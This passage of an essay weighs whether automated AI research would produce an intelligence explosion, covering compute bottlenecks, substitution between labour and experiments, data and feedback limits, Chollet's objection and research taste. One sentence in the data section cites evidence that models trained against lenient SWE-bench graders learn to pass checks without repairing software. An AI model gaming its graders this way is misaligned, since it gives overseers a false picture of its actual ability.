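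h × e^(−x−y) + (1 − h) × e^(−x)

Here x and y measure how much people and robots have searched, adjusted for how fast each finds apples. The first term counts low apples, which both can pick, and the second counts high apples, which only people can pick.

Suppose a robot can reach 60 percent of the apples on a tree. Alone on a full tree, it leaves 40 percent, however long it searches. If people have already picked half the apples at every height, the robot can reduce what remains from 50 percent to 20 percent. A second identical robot couldn't pick any of the rest, but more people could. If robots find apples ten times as fast as people for the same money, the best plan is to use robots until they have picked about 93 percent of the apples that were within their reach when they started, and then pay people.

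AI agents showed this pattern in early 2026. Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on a small language model. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that worked together, which cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11 percent. In a public contest to train a similar model quickly, a new training method from human researchers had cut the time by 21 percent, while two AI contributions saved about 1 percent each. Cunningham and colleagues report a later METR test on the same contest, in which agents found cheap improvements at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run.

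The natural reply is that new models can solve problems that earlier ones could not. Cunningham and Shetty expect each generation to bring a burst of progress, though overall progress could look smooth if companies release models often. They quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who said that AI had helped to solve about fifty of Erdős's problems, that some six hundred remained, and that the next big advance might solve a few more. By October, AI had proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which was far from easy. The limits of one generation of agents are therefore weak evidence about the limits of the next, at least in mathematics.

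As an analogy for AI research, Cunningham and Shetty also consider robots that grow taller by eating the apples they pick. A robot that grows 10 centimetres can reach new apples, which might make its successor another 8 centimetres taller. If the gains kept shrinking at this rate, the robots would never grow more than 50 centimetres in total without human help. If each gain were larger than the one before, their growth would accelerate for as long as the apples stayed dense enough.

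Automated AI research can stall if the next useful discoveries are too hard for the current systems, even when many discoveries remain. This is a more serious problem for the inevitability argument than slow growth. Human researchers could make some of those discoveries and restart progress, but full automation removes them. A complete AI researcher would by definition be at least as capable as human researchers, so a gap that stops today's agents needn't stop it. If developing general intelligence is beyond human researchers too, even a complete AI researcher will get there only if the discoveries it can make are enough to make its successors more capable.

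## Computing power for experiments

The growth equation includes the number of researchers but not the chips they need to run experiments. An AI researcher might think of a hundred changes that could improve its successor, but theory rarely shows which of them will work. Suppose a convincing test uses 1 percent of the compute needed to train a leading model. A company can then run a hundred tests with the compute of one full training run, however many researchers it has.

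Tests on much smaller models need less computing power, but their results may not hold for large ones. A million automated researchers with few chips might therefore achieve little, because they would have many promising ideas and no way to find out which were right. Running the researchers would also take chips away from the experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models when AI labour can replace human labour in research, leaves the best division of compute among these uses to future work.

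Experiments took up most of OpenAI's research compute even before AI could do much of the research. In 2024 the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development, but only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of released models, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). The other 90 percent went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Epoch AI derived the total from documents that OpenAI had shown investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. Final runs took about 23 percent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. Spending probably overstates the experiments' share of computation, because chips are idle more often between short runs and after failed ones.

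The 2024 figures are out of date. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute of all kinds in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

### Replacing chips with researchers

How much a shortage of chips would slow automated research depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists often describe this kind of trade-off with a constant-elasticity formula:

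R = (½E^ρ + ½N^ρ)^(1/ρ)

E is experiment compute, N is research labour, and R is the research effort they produce together. All three equal 1 at the start, and the two weights of ½ make compute and labour equally important at that point. The exponent ρ (rho) determines how easily one input can replace the other, though economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, like drivers and buses, and a large supply of one is of little use without the other. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes.

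Suppose the supply of chips is fixed, so E stays at 1, while automation multiplies N. If ρ is negative, N^ρ shrinks towards zero as N grows, and R approaches (½)^(1/ρ). For ρ = −0.4 this limit is 2^2.5, or about 5.7. For ρ = −0.2 it is 2^5, or 32. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes R = √(E × N), so R grows without limit as N grows.

| Research labour | Effort at ρ = −0.4 (σ = 0.71) | Effort at ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83) | Effort at ρ = 0 (σ = 1) |
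|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 1 million times | 5.6 | 23.6 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No limit |

The three columns hardly differ when labour increases tenfold. When it increases a millionfold, effort rises to less than six times its original level in the most pessimistic column and to a thousand times in the most optimistic.

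The cap limits the pace of research but not how far it can eventually go. In the earlier example, a fixed staff needed 56 years to achieve a thousandfold gain in algorithmic efficiency if β was 0.5, and 909 years if β was 1. With research effort held at 5.7 times its starting level, those times fall to about 10 and 161 years. A shortage of chips could therefore rule out general intelligence arriving soon without changing whether it eventually arrives.

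It could also rule out an intelligence explosion. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put the formula into the growth equation to work out when algorithms would improve explosively on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, r has to be above 1, as before. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research has to be above 1, so with equal shares r has to be above 2. If σ is below 1, an explosion happens only if β is negative, meaning each discovery makes the next easier to find. A fixed staff of humans could then set off an explosion without any automation, which they find fairly implausible.

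### Two estimates with opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure σ from AI companies' choices. If chips get cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily use chips in place of people will buy many more chips per researcher, while one that needs both in fixed proportions will keep the ratio about the same. The data consisted of 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

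Measuring the companies' research compute directly gave a σ of 2.58. On this estimate, researchers can easily make up for missing chips, and a shortage of compute would not stop an intelligence explosion.

They also measured the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, by dividing its research compute by the compute it used to train its models. This gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

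The two answers differ because the price of a unit of compute fell dramatically relative to wages, while training runs grew so quickly that the cost of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies also spent a growing share of their money on compute, as one would expect if they were replacing people with cheaper chips. But if the input is counted in experiments, that growing share went to something that was getting more expensive, which suggests companies could not do without it.

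The data can't show which version is right. Companies rarely publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Any other constant ratio would give the same σ. If the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and the one based on experiments could be badly wrong, because assuming a constant ratio means assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The headcounts also include staff who do no research. One result does count against the more optimistic estimate. If only the raw amount of compute mattered, taking the size of training runs into account shouldn't have changed σ, but σ changed completely.

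Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest better ways to measure σ. A company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### The dispute between Epoch and Davidson

Because there is no good estimate of σ for AI research, people have used one from manufacturing. Epoch AI, which acknowledged that it knew of no good estimate for AI research, argued in a blog post that σ between labour and capital in American factories is about 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. If AI research were similar, an explosion driven by software alone would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

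Tom Davidson replied in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) that economists usually estimate σ from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two, while automation could change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as a company's best employee instead of its median one. That is about the largest gain the formula allows at ρ = −0.4, even with unlimited labour.

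Davidson adds that estimates of ρ tend to be higher over longer periods, possibly because firms reorganise production to use whatever they have plenty of. A factory might need years to do this, but he thinks fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. They could, for example, stop unpromising experiments early or concentrate on improvements that need little compute to test.

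His strongest argument is that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given capability. E then grows with N, and when both inputs double, R doubles, whatever the value of ρ. The cap disappears, and the condition for an explosion is again that r is above 1.

A sceptic can answer that experiments have to keep up with the leading models, which also benefit from better algorithms. If efficiency doubles, a company can train a better model with the same compute, and a test at 1 percent of that scale still uses as much compute as before. Better algorithms then don't increase the number of near-frontier experiments the company can run.

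Davidson has two replies. The first is that researchers may be able to learn what they need from experiments that use an ever smaller fraction of the compute in a full training run. The second is that algorithmic progress didn't slow over the past decade, even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell considerably because training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute. The second reply is weaker than it looks, because each company may have kept running as many experiments by spending more. A company that raises its spending on a model from $1 million to $100 million can still devote half of its training compute to 500 experiments, each at 0.1 percent of full scale.

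### Running the formula backwards

In the online comments on *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a critic attacked the formula itself. The critic imagined a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times as slowly as an ordinary employee. Bob could use the same formula to conclude that adding even billions of superintelligent colleagues would make progress only a few times faster. That is absurd, because today's companies already make progress far more than a few times faster than Bob would.

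The absurd result comes from assuming that chips and labour matter equally in Bob's world. Starting the formula from a present-day company and cutting its labour to a ten-thousandth reduces effort at ρ = −0.4 to about 1/1,900 of its present level. Going from there to unlimited labour would multiply effort by more than 10,000. The low cap therefore applies only when the two inputs start roughly in balance. Davidson argues that today's companies are near such a balance, because they pay very high salaries for the best researchers and those researchers still ask for more chips.

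The critic's second objection is harder to answer. Compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and research labour by only three or four. If the two were poor substitutes, labour should have become such a tight bottleneck that extra chips were almost worthless, and companies should have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on chips. Instead, the share grew. Davidson accepted this as a compelling argument against the simple formula and became more confident that ρ is above −0.2 if one uses that formula. But he noted that the argument is weaker if E is the number of near-frontier experiments, which has changed much less than the amount of compute.

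The critic also imagined a company with OpenAI's resources but staffed by aliens who think at a tenth of human speed. The best of them is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. If this company would be ten times slower than OpenAI, then a company whose staff were faster and better than OpenAI's by a similar margin should be about ten times faster. It would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of better researchers ran out at exactly the level people have reached. Davidson thinks this is probably the strongest argument against a low cap, even when E counts experiments. A defender of the cap would have to say that extra chips would be useless to the aliens, even though the aliens could use them to test thousands of designs automatically.

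In the essay, Davidson put ρ between −0.2 and 0, which implies either a cap of at least 32 or no cap at all. He gave a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware, despite the shortage of chips. Someone who thinks that unlikely could still expect general intelligence within a few years, because it may need a much smaller gain and because companies keep buying chips.

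### Methods that need large models

Davidson's case depends partly on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that they can. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train language models by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where this gain came from.

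Researchers replaced some components of a small modern Transformer with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the improvements they tested cut the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9, even compared with an LSTM, the leading type of language model before the Transformer. Multiplying the separate gains would have given a factor of 21.7, so some of the improvements overlapped.

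Gundlach and colleagues then trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes. The LSTMs needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformers to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the scale of large training runs in 2023, they estimated that the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A later correction to how developers divide compute between larger models and more text reduced it by another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 percent of the 3,360-fold total gain that the researchers could reconstruct.

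Cunningham and colleagues summarise the result as a gain of about 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times a year at the frontier. Over ten years, the slower rate gives a 58-fold gain and the faster one about 9,500-fold. The latest version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues implies a frontier rate of about 2.1 times a year. These frontier figures are rough because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. If the measured difference in how the two designs improve with scale were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total gain could range from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold.

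If the finding is right, some of the apparent progress in algorithms came from buying chips. If nobody had invented anything since the "mixture of experts", a Transformer that uses only part of its network for each piece of text, its measured advantage over an LSTM would still have grown by about 63 percent a year as companies trained larger models. Its advantage over an ordinary Transformer would have stayed at a factor of two, which would count as no progress. An estimate of r based on progress since the LSTM may therefore be too high for a laboratory that has stopped adding chips.

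Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the level of the algorithms and T is the training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms no longer help, and capability stays at T². Raising T from 10 to 100 would raise this ceiling from 100 to 10,000. The ceiling is a more serious problem for the inevitability argument than a limit on the pace of research, because general intelligence would never arrive if it required capability above the ceiling and nobody added chips.

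But researchers may have favoured such methods only because compute was growing. Academic laboratories, which have few chips, already look to some extent for methods that use them more efficiently, and an automated researcher with a fixed supply would have strong reason to do the same. The evidence from Gundlach and colleagues shows where past progress came from, but it can't show that no other kind of progress is possible.

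Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses an earlier version of their results to estimate the effect of holding compute fixed. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months with growing compute, but only about every 13 months at a fixed and fairly small scale, where nearly all of the gain came from the Transformer. The essay adds that this dependence on scale could count for or against an explosion. If larger training runs make new kinds of algorithm useful, automated researchers who start with far more compute than today's companies have might find many improvements that are now out of reach.

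Larger runs also make good ideas easier to recognise. In a full-scale run today, even a badly built Transformer would obviously beat an LSTM. At small scale the advantage is modest, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that some valuable methods might even make small models worse. An automated laboratory that tested everything on small models could therefore reject the most valuable ideas.

### How long training takes

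More chips would allow more experiments at once, but each experiment still takes time. A model learns through a long series of adjustments to its weights, each starting from the result of the one before. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run of GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model, took between 90 and 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 chips. If every new generation of AI researchers took 120 days to train, there could be only about three generations a year, however quickly each one worked.

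Eth and Davidson answer, in a report for Forethought, that better algorithms have made training and experiments more efficient in the past, so both could keep getting faster. If each training run took half as long as the last, an endless series beginning with a 120-day run would take 240 days in total. But a company that uses an efficiency gain to shorten training can't use the same gain to make the model more capable. With a threefold gain, it could train an equally good model in 40 days or a better one in 120.

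Some improvements, such as better software around a finished model, don't require waiting for a new model to train. Even at three generations a year, ten generations would take a little over three years. Training time is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI could go from human level to vastly superhuman in a few weeks, but only a weak reason to doubt that general intelligence could arrive within a decade.

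### How many researchers can work at once

The growth equation allows for wasted effort through λ, but it assumes that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Enough researchers could then make progress arbitrarily fast. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, call this implausible. Even infinitely many brilliant researchers could not make unlimited progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

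*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) proposes a model with a ceiling on how much research effort, human or AI, can be put to use at one time. The ceiling depends on "parallelization technology", the tools and methods for dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results. Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents is one example. In the model, once a laboratory has more researchers than this technology can coordinate, adding more achieves nothing until the technology improves.

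What happens after full automation then depends on how quickly the ceiling rises.

| How fast parallelization technology improves | Result of full automation |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research inputs grow | The usual condition for an explosion still applies |
| Faster than technology in general, but slower than research inputs | An explosion still happens, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth | Growth may be faster than before, but it doesn't keep accelerating |

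AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and share code and experiment logs immediately. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling sharply, but only once. Copies of one model think too much alike, as Salvaggio objected, but Trammell expects that developers could eventually make them differ more than people do.

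Hardly anyone has studied how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time. This would show when extra agents start mostly repeating each other's work, and how far better coordination tools can delay that point. He still thinks full automation will probably lead to a technological explosion. Even if the ceiling rises only fast enough for exponential growth, progress could be as fast as in the earlier example, where a thousandfold gain took 6.3 years.

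## Data and feedback from the world

A laboratory with unlimited researchers and chips could still get stuck if its models had nothing new to learn from. A model's training examples largely determine what it can do. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a standard formula for the error a language model makes when it predicts text:

error = minimum + j / (model size)^m + k / (amount of data)^n

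The minimum is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text is partly unpredictable. The letters j, k, m and n are constants. A larger model shrinks the second term, and more data shrinks the third. If these two terms are equal, an infinitely large model trained on the same data removes only half of the avoidable error. After that, a better algorithm helps only if it gets more out of the data.

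Most training starts with existing text, such as books, web pages and computer code. Models learn programming especially well from text because code is the programmer's actual work. For most other jobs, people have written about the work without recording how they did it. Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. His example is Claude, which can write convincing advice about the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

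A model can practise on tasks that are scored automatically, such as coding and mathematics. How much it can practise depends mainly on the supply of chips and of people or AIs who can write good tasks.

Some data can come only from the world, such as whether a patient recovers or a new product sells. Reed argues that more efficient learning doesn't help where the relevant data doesn't exist, since a model that learns a thousand times as much from each example still learns nothing from zero examples.

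### How much past progress came from data

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data. He compares Meta's Llama 2 (2023) with Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025), which has a nearly identical design but performs far better. Millidge credits Qwen3's training data, which included huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, whereas Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages. He suspects that Llama 2 would still do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests.

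Millidge bases this view on experience and doesn't give detailed evidence. It made him slightly more doubtful that general intelligence will arrive soon. He thinks that if companies have to pay experts to demonstrate one skill after another, their models still lack the core of human learning, and covering every skill this way would take a very long time.

Lambert takes a similar view in *State of play of AI progress* (2025). He reports that companies commonly buy training data that looks almost identical to the questions in a benchmark, so a rapid rise in scores may be little evidence of improvement in other abilities. He also thinks that good data research depends on intuition. While building the Tülu 3 model, his team found that a small synthetic dataset for following instructions also improved mathematics and reasoning. Lambert calls this a lucky find that nobody could have reached by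 optimising a score. But an automated researcher could test thousands of datasets on every skill it could measure, and would make such finds more often.

Ho and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, that better algorithms mostly help by getting more out of existing data. They fitted the formula to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 and allowed each unit of model size and each unit of data to become more effective every year. Of the improvement between an early neural network from 2012 and GPT-3, they attributed 17 percent to more efficient use of data and only 2 percent to more efficient use of model size. Larger models and datasets accounted for the rest. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a reason to think data will not become a bottleneck.

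But the formula can't distinguish a better algorithm from better text. If a team replaces spam with textbooks, its model learns more per word, just as it would with a better learning method. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and their result is compatible with Millidge's claim. They also measured how well models predict Wikipedia and newspaper text, and data aimed at coding or mathematics might barely improve those predictions. In 2026 Anson Ho, one of the lead authors, wrote in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that most of the progress might come from better data, though he wasn't sure the numbers supported this.

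Millidge had proposed settling the question by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a very similar experiment, using a published training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. The 2025 data cut the compute needed for a given score on ten fairly easy benchmarks by a factor of 12, and the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of about 15, much less than the product of the two gains, 44, so the gains probably overlap.

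This is direct evidence for Millidge's claim, but only for small models. The largest training runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-thousandth of what AlphaStar needed. Careful data selection helps small models most, because they have little capacity to spare for low-quality data, while some improvements to the training recipe help only large models. Repeating the experiment at a much larger scale would show which gains persist there. It would also have to cover synthetic data, post-training and harder tests, which this experiment left out.

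Even if Millidge is right, an automated researcher might be able to produce much of the progress. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel argues that the past gains came from filtering text and generating synthetic data, which machine learning researchers did without expertise in other fields. AI could do the same work, and could test each new dataset by training a model on it. The experiment supports Patel on filtering, but it didn't test synthetic data. Most of its datasets were also selected from the same collection of web pages, and filtering cannot add skills that nobody wrote down.

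### Data an automated researcher could make

An AI can write its own training text. This works well in mathematics, where a model can generate many problems, attempt them, and keep only the solutions that pass a check. A strong model can also train a smaller one. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities and needed only 3 percent of the compute. This kind of training reduces the compute needed for existing abilities, but it doesn't improve the best model.

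Without a reliable check, a model may train its successor on its own mistakes. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes another problem, the "paradigm tax". Today's models understand the Transformer because people have written millions of tutorials, discussions and programs about it. An AI that invented a replacement would start with little more than its own paper and would have to produce the rest of the material itself. Training only on synthetic text also often works less well than training on a mix of synthetic and human text.

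AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours through self-play, in which a system learns by competing against itself. Self-play works for chess because the rules fully describe the game and a program can determine who won. Negotiation has no such rules, so two copies of a model could practise on each other for years and become expert at negotiating with each other without learning to negotiate well with people.

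Driving is a harder case than chess, even though developers can simulate roads. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* cites a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in which self-driving cars followed a path similar to AlphaZero's but took decades instead of hours. Safety limits how quickly developers can learn from driving on real roads.

AI can already help write the software for training environments, as the employee who generated a thousand of them showed, but it is harder to build a reliable way to score what a model does in them. Reed says human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of software repair. A model that trains against such a grader can get better at passing without getting much better at repairing software.

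Building environments also still depends on people. Mechanize, which builds them, has described one engineer spending a week on an environment to fix a single weakness in a leading model. Peter McIntyre, who runs a similar company called Trajectory Labs, told Transformer that there are too few experts to hire and that "if you try to do it too quickly, you'll just produce slop".

AI research suffers less from these problems than most work, because AI companies can observe the work as it happens and study every failure. Forethought therefore expects a lack of data to slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it. The largest slowdown might come when AI passes the best human experts, since people could no longer supply better examples for it to copy. The AI would have to produce its own, by thinking for longer or by setting itself problems that are easier to check than to solve.

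Forethought argues that this handicap would be about the same at every later stage. In the earlier example of an intelligence explosion, the steps took 12 months, then 9, then 6.75 and so on, for a total of 48. If every step takes 50 percent longer, the total is 72 months, but each step is still shorter than the last. The argument fails if the handicap keeps growing. If the factor by which it lengthens each step grew by a third every time, all the steps would take equally long and the acceleration would end. That could happen if checking an AI's work got much harder as the AI improved.

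### Waiting for outcomes

Outside the laboratory, the number of examples an AI needs matters less than how long it has to wait for each one. Suppose an AI needs 10,000 outcomes to become good at running advertising campaigns and must wait a month for each. A single deployment, running one campaign at a time, would need 10,000 months, or 833 years. A thousand deployments that share what they learn would need ten months. The last column shows the same calculation for a skill with a five-year wait, such as choosing treatments for a disease that progresses slowly.

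| Outcomes needed | Deployments at once | If each outcome takes a month | If each outcome takes five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 833 years | 50,000 years |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 months | 50 years |
| 100 | 1 | 8.3 years | 500 years |
| 100 | 100 | 1 month | 5 years |

A system that learns from 100 outcomes can finish in a month with only 100 deployments. It also makes far fewer expensive mistakes while it learns, so more customers might be willing to try it. But learning still takes at least as long as the wait for one outcome, however many deployments there are, and a company that runs them all at once can't use the first result to improve the second attempt.

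Some skills take many observed outcomes to acquire, however well the system learns. Suppose one advertisement persuades 50 percent of customers and another persuades 52 percent. By the usual statistical standards, a company would have to show each advertisement to nearly 10,000 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. An AI could detect it with fewer people only if it already knew something useful about the customers.

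Forethought expects automated researchers to find a learning method that needs no more examples than people do, and expects that a few months of data would then be enough to learn most jobs. It argues that learning methods carry over to new fields much better than trained models do. For example, the method behind AlphaZero works for both chess and Go, even though a model trained on chess is bad at Go. Patel adds that a laboratory could measure progress towards learning from as few examples as people need by testing how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen.

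Reed doubts that researchers in a data centre could tell which learning method was best without a varied set of real problems to test the methods on. He expects superhuman ability outside coding to come only after companies have adopted AI throughout the economy. Customers would then have to share their data, or AI companies would have to enter one industry after another to collect it themselves. Wide use could also speed up learning, since economic growth produces more data, as Cunningham and colleagues point out.

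According to Transformer, the two sides disagree mainly about when this will happen, and sceptics expect it to take perhaps five years, 20 years or longer. Like a shortage of chips, slow feedback is therefore mainly a reason to doubt that general intelligence will arrive soon. But it also means an automated researcher could not do everything alone, because people would have to let it practise on their businesses, roads and patients.

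### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library, made a more general objection in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so nobody can raise it indefinitely by improving the brain alone. A clever person who grew up 10,000 years ago, with no writing and few intellectual challenges, could not have done modern science. He added that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world today. In Chollet's view, civilisation as a whole designs AI, and no single machine could do the same.

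Yudkowsky responded in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by his Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He agreed that a mind needs some experience to solve a particular problem, but said the amount need not be large. After three days of self-play, AlphaGo Zero surpassed all the knowledge of Go that people had accumulated over many generations. He also thought that differences between people reveal little about what a very different mind could do, just as the cleverest chimpanzee is a poor guide to whether humans can reach the Moon.

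AlphaGo Zero refutes the general claim that one system can't outdo what a civilisation has learned. But Go is an unusually favourable example, because a computer can simulate the whole environment. Chollet's argument is most convincing for problems where such a complete simulation isn't possible.

Chollet also argued that when one part of a system improves, another part becomes the bottleneck, and that science has therefore advanced at a roughly steady pace despite its growing resources. He repeated the point about bottlenecks in a later interview, *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, while accepting that self-improvement is real. Yudkowsky answered that people often find ways around bottlenecks, and that this is why the world economy has kept growing exponentially. He guessed that researchers who thought 1,000 times as fast might make progress only 50 times as fast, which would still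 be an enormous change.

In *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017) agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains a person's influence on history. But he thought scientific progress had been accelerating, because scientists use each discovery to make others, as when quantum physics led to better computers. He expected the acceleration to continue mainly through better tools, without anyone having to simulate a population of geniuses.

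Barak's and Chollet's accounts both allow for general intelligence. Chollet expected future AIs to contribute to civilisation, and civilisation to use them to build more capable ones. If he is right, the automated researcher would be one contributor among many, and its existence would guarantee general intelligence only if the rest of civilisation kept contributing too.

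## Research taste: choosing what to try

An automated researcher has to decide how to use its chips and data, however plentiful they are. Research taste is the skill of making those decisions well. It matters whenever a researcher faces an open question "without an obvious way to find the right answer", as *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) puts it. The paper distinguishes choosing a problem from choosing how to approach it.

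Taste is easier to test if we divide it further into choosing a problem, choosing the next experiment, predicting a result, and knowing when to stop. In the earlier example of a new training rule, a researcher uses taste to judge whether the rule is worth studying, which test to run first, what score to expect, and whether to give up after a disappointing score. Coding and running the tests takes a different skill, so an AI could be excellent at carrying out plans and still choose bad ones.

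### Buying success with more experiments

Suppose one idea in 100 works. A researcher then needs about 1,000 experiments to get ten successes, and a researcher whose choices succeed half as often needs 2,000. In general,

experiments needed = successes wanted / success rate

so halving the success rate does as much damage as halving the supply of experiment compute.

If each experiment uses one chip for an hour, at $2.50 an hour, the extra thousand experiments cost $2,500 and a company can run them all at once, so poor taste hardly matters. But if each experiment occupies a large cluster for a month, the better researcher waits about eight years for a single success and the worse one nearly 17.

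Poor choices also produce more false alarms. Suppose a small test detects 80 percent of the good ideas but also passes 5 percent of the bad ones. The better researcher's 1,000 experiments produce 8 real discoveries and about 50 false ones, while the worse researcher's 2,000 produce the same 8 real discoveries and about 100 false ones. Telling the real discoveries from the false ones takes larger tests, and the worse researcher has nearly twice as many results to retest.

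For the claim that general intelligence would arrive eventually, a low success rate is much less of a problem. If every try has the same chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *N* tries is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each independent try has a probability *p* of 1 in 100 of succeeding, the chance of at least one success passes 99 percent after 459 tries. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, it takes about 46,000. More experiments don't help if *p* is zero, which happens when the researcher would never propose the necessary idea, or would test it and fail to see that it had worked.

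### Choosing the next experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this part of taste in units of compute. The study gave 20 models eight research problems in areas such as selecting training data and fine-tuning a model. The model being tested only described experiments and interpreted the results, while the same second AI wrote the code in every run. Each run had 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip and was limited to one experiment at a time. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt on each problem became the standard.

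If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, averaging 2.3 with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and a run with an expert cost $9,123, including salary. Among leading models, the multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and about every three months after that.

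The quality of the final result, compared with the expert's, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. So the recent models mostly got faster at reaching results that a good expert could also reach. Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Most were tuned versions of known recipes or new combinations of known parts, and none contained a major component that was new to the literature. None of the human submissions did either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little to invent one.

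The problems were unusually convenient because each came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of them, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop isn't statistically significant, and the experts the model was compared with could see their scores. Still, researchers at an AI company often have to invent their own measure of progress, so the version without a score is closer to their work.

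In a different test, Anthropic took moments from real research sessions and compared the next step a person had taken with one that Claude proposed. Claude's step won 51 percent of the comparisons, and a later model's step won 64 percent. The personal blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* gives these figures as 50 and 60 percent and concludes that taste is also being automated.

But Anthropic had picked these 129 moments because the human had gone wrong. A weaker chess player will often find better moves than a stronger player's worst ones. On 127 other moments, where the human had chosen well, Claude's step won only about 20 percent of the time. That sample is biased the other way, since it leaves Claude little room to improve on the human.

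Neither percentage describes an ordinary day of research. If people go wrong in a share *e* of all moments, and the two samples are typical of their kind, Claude's overall rate of winning is

0.64 × e + 0.20 × (1 − e)

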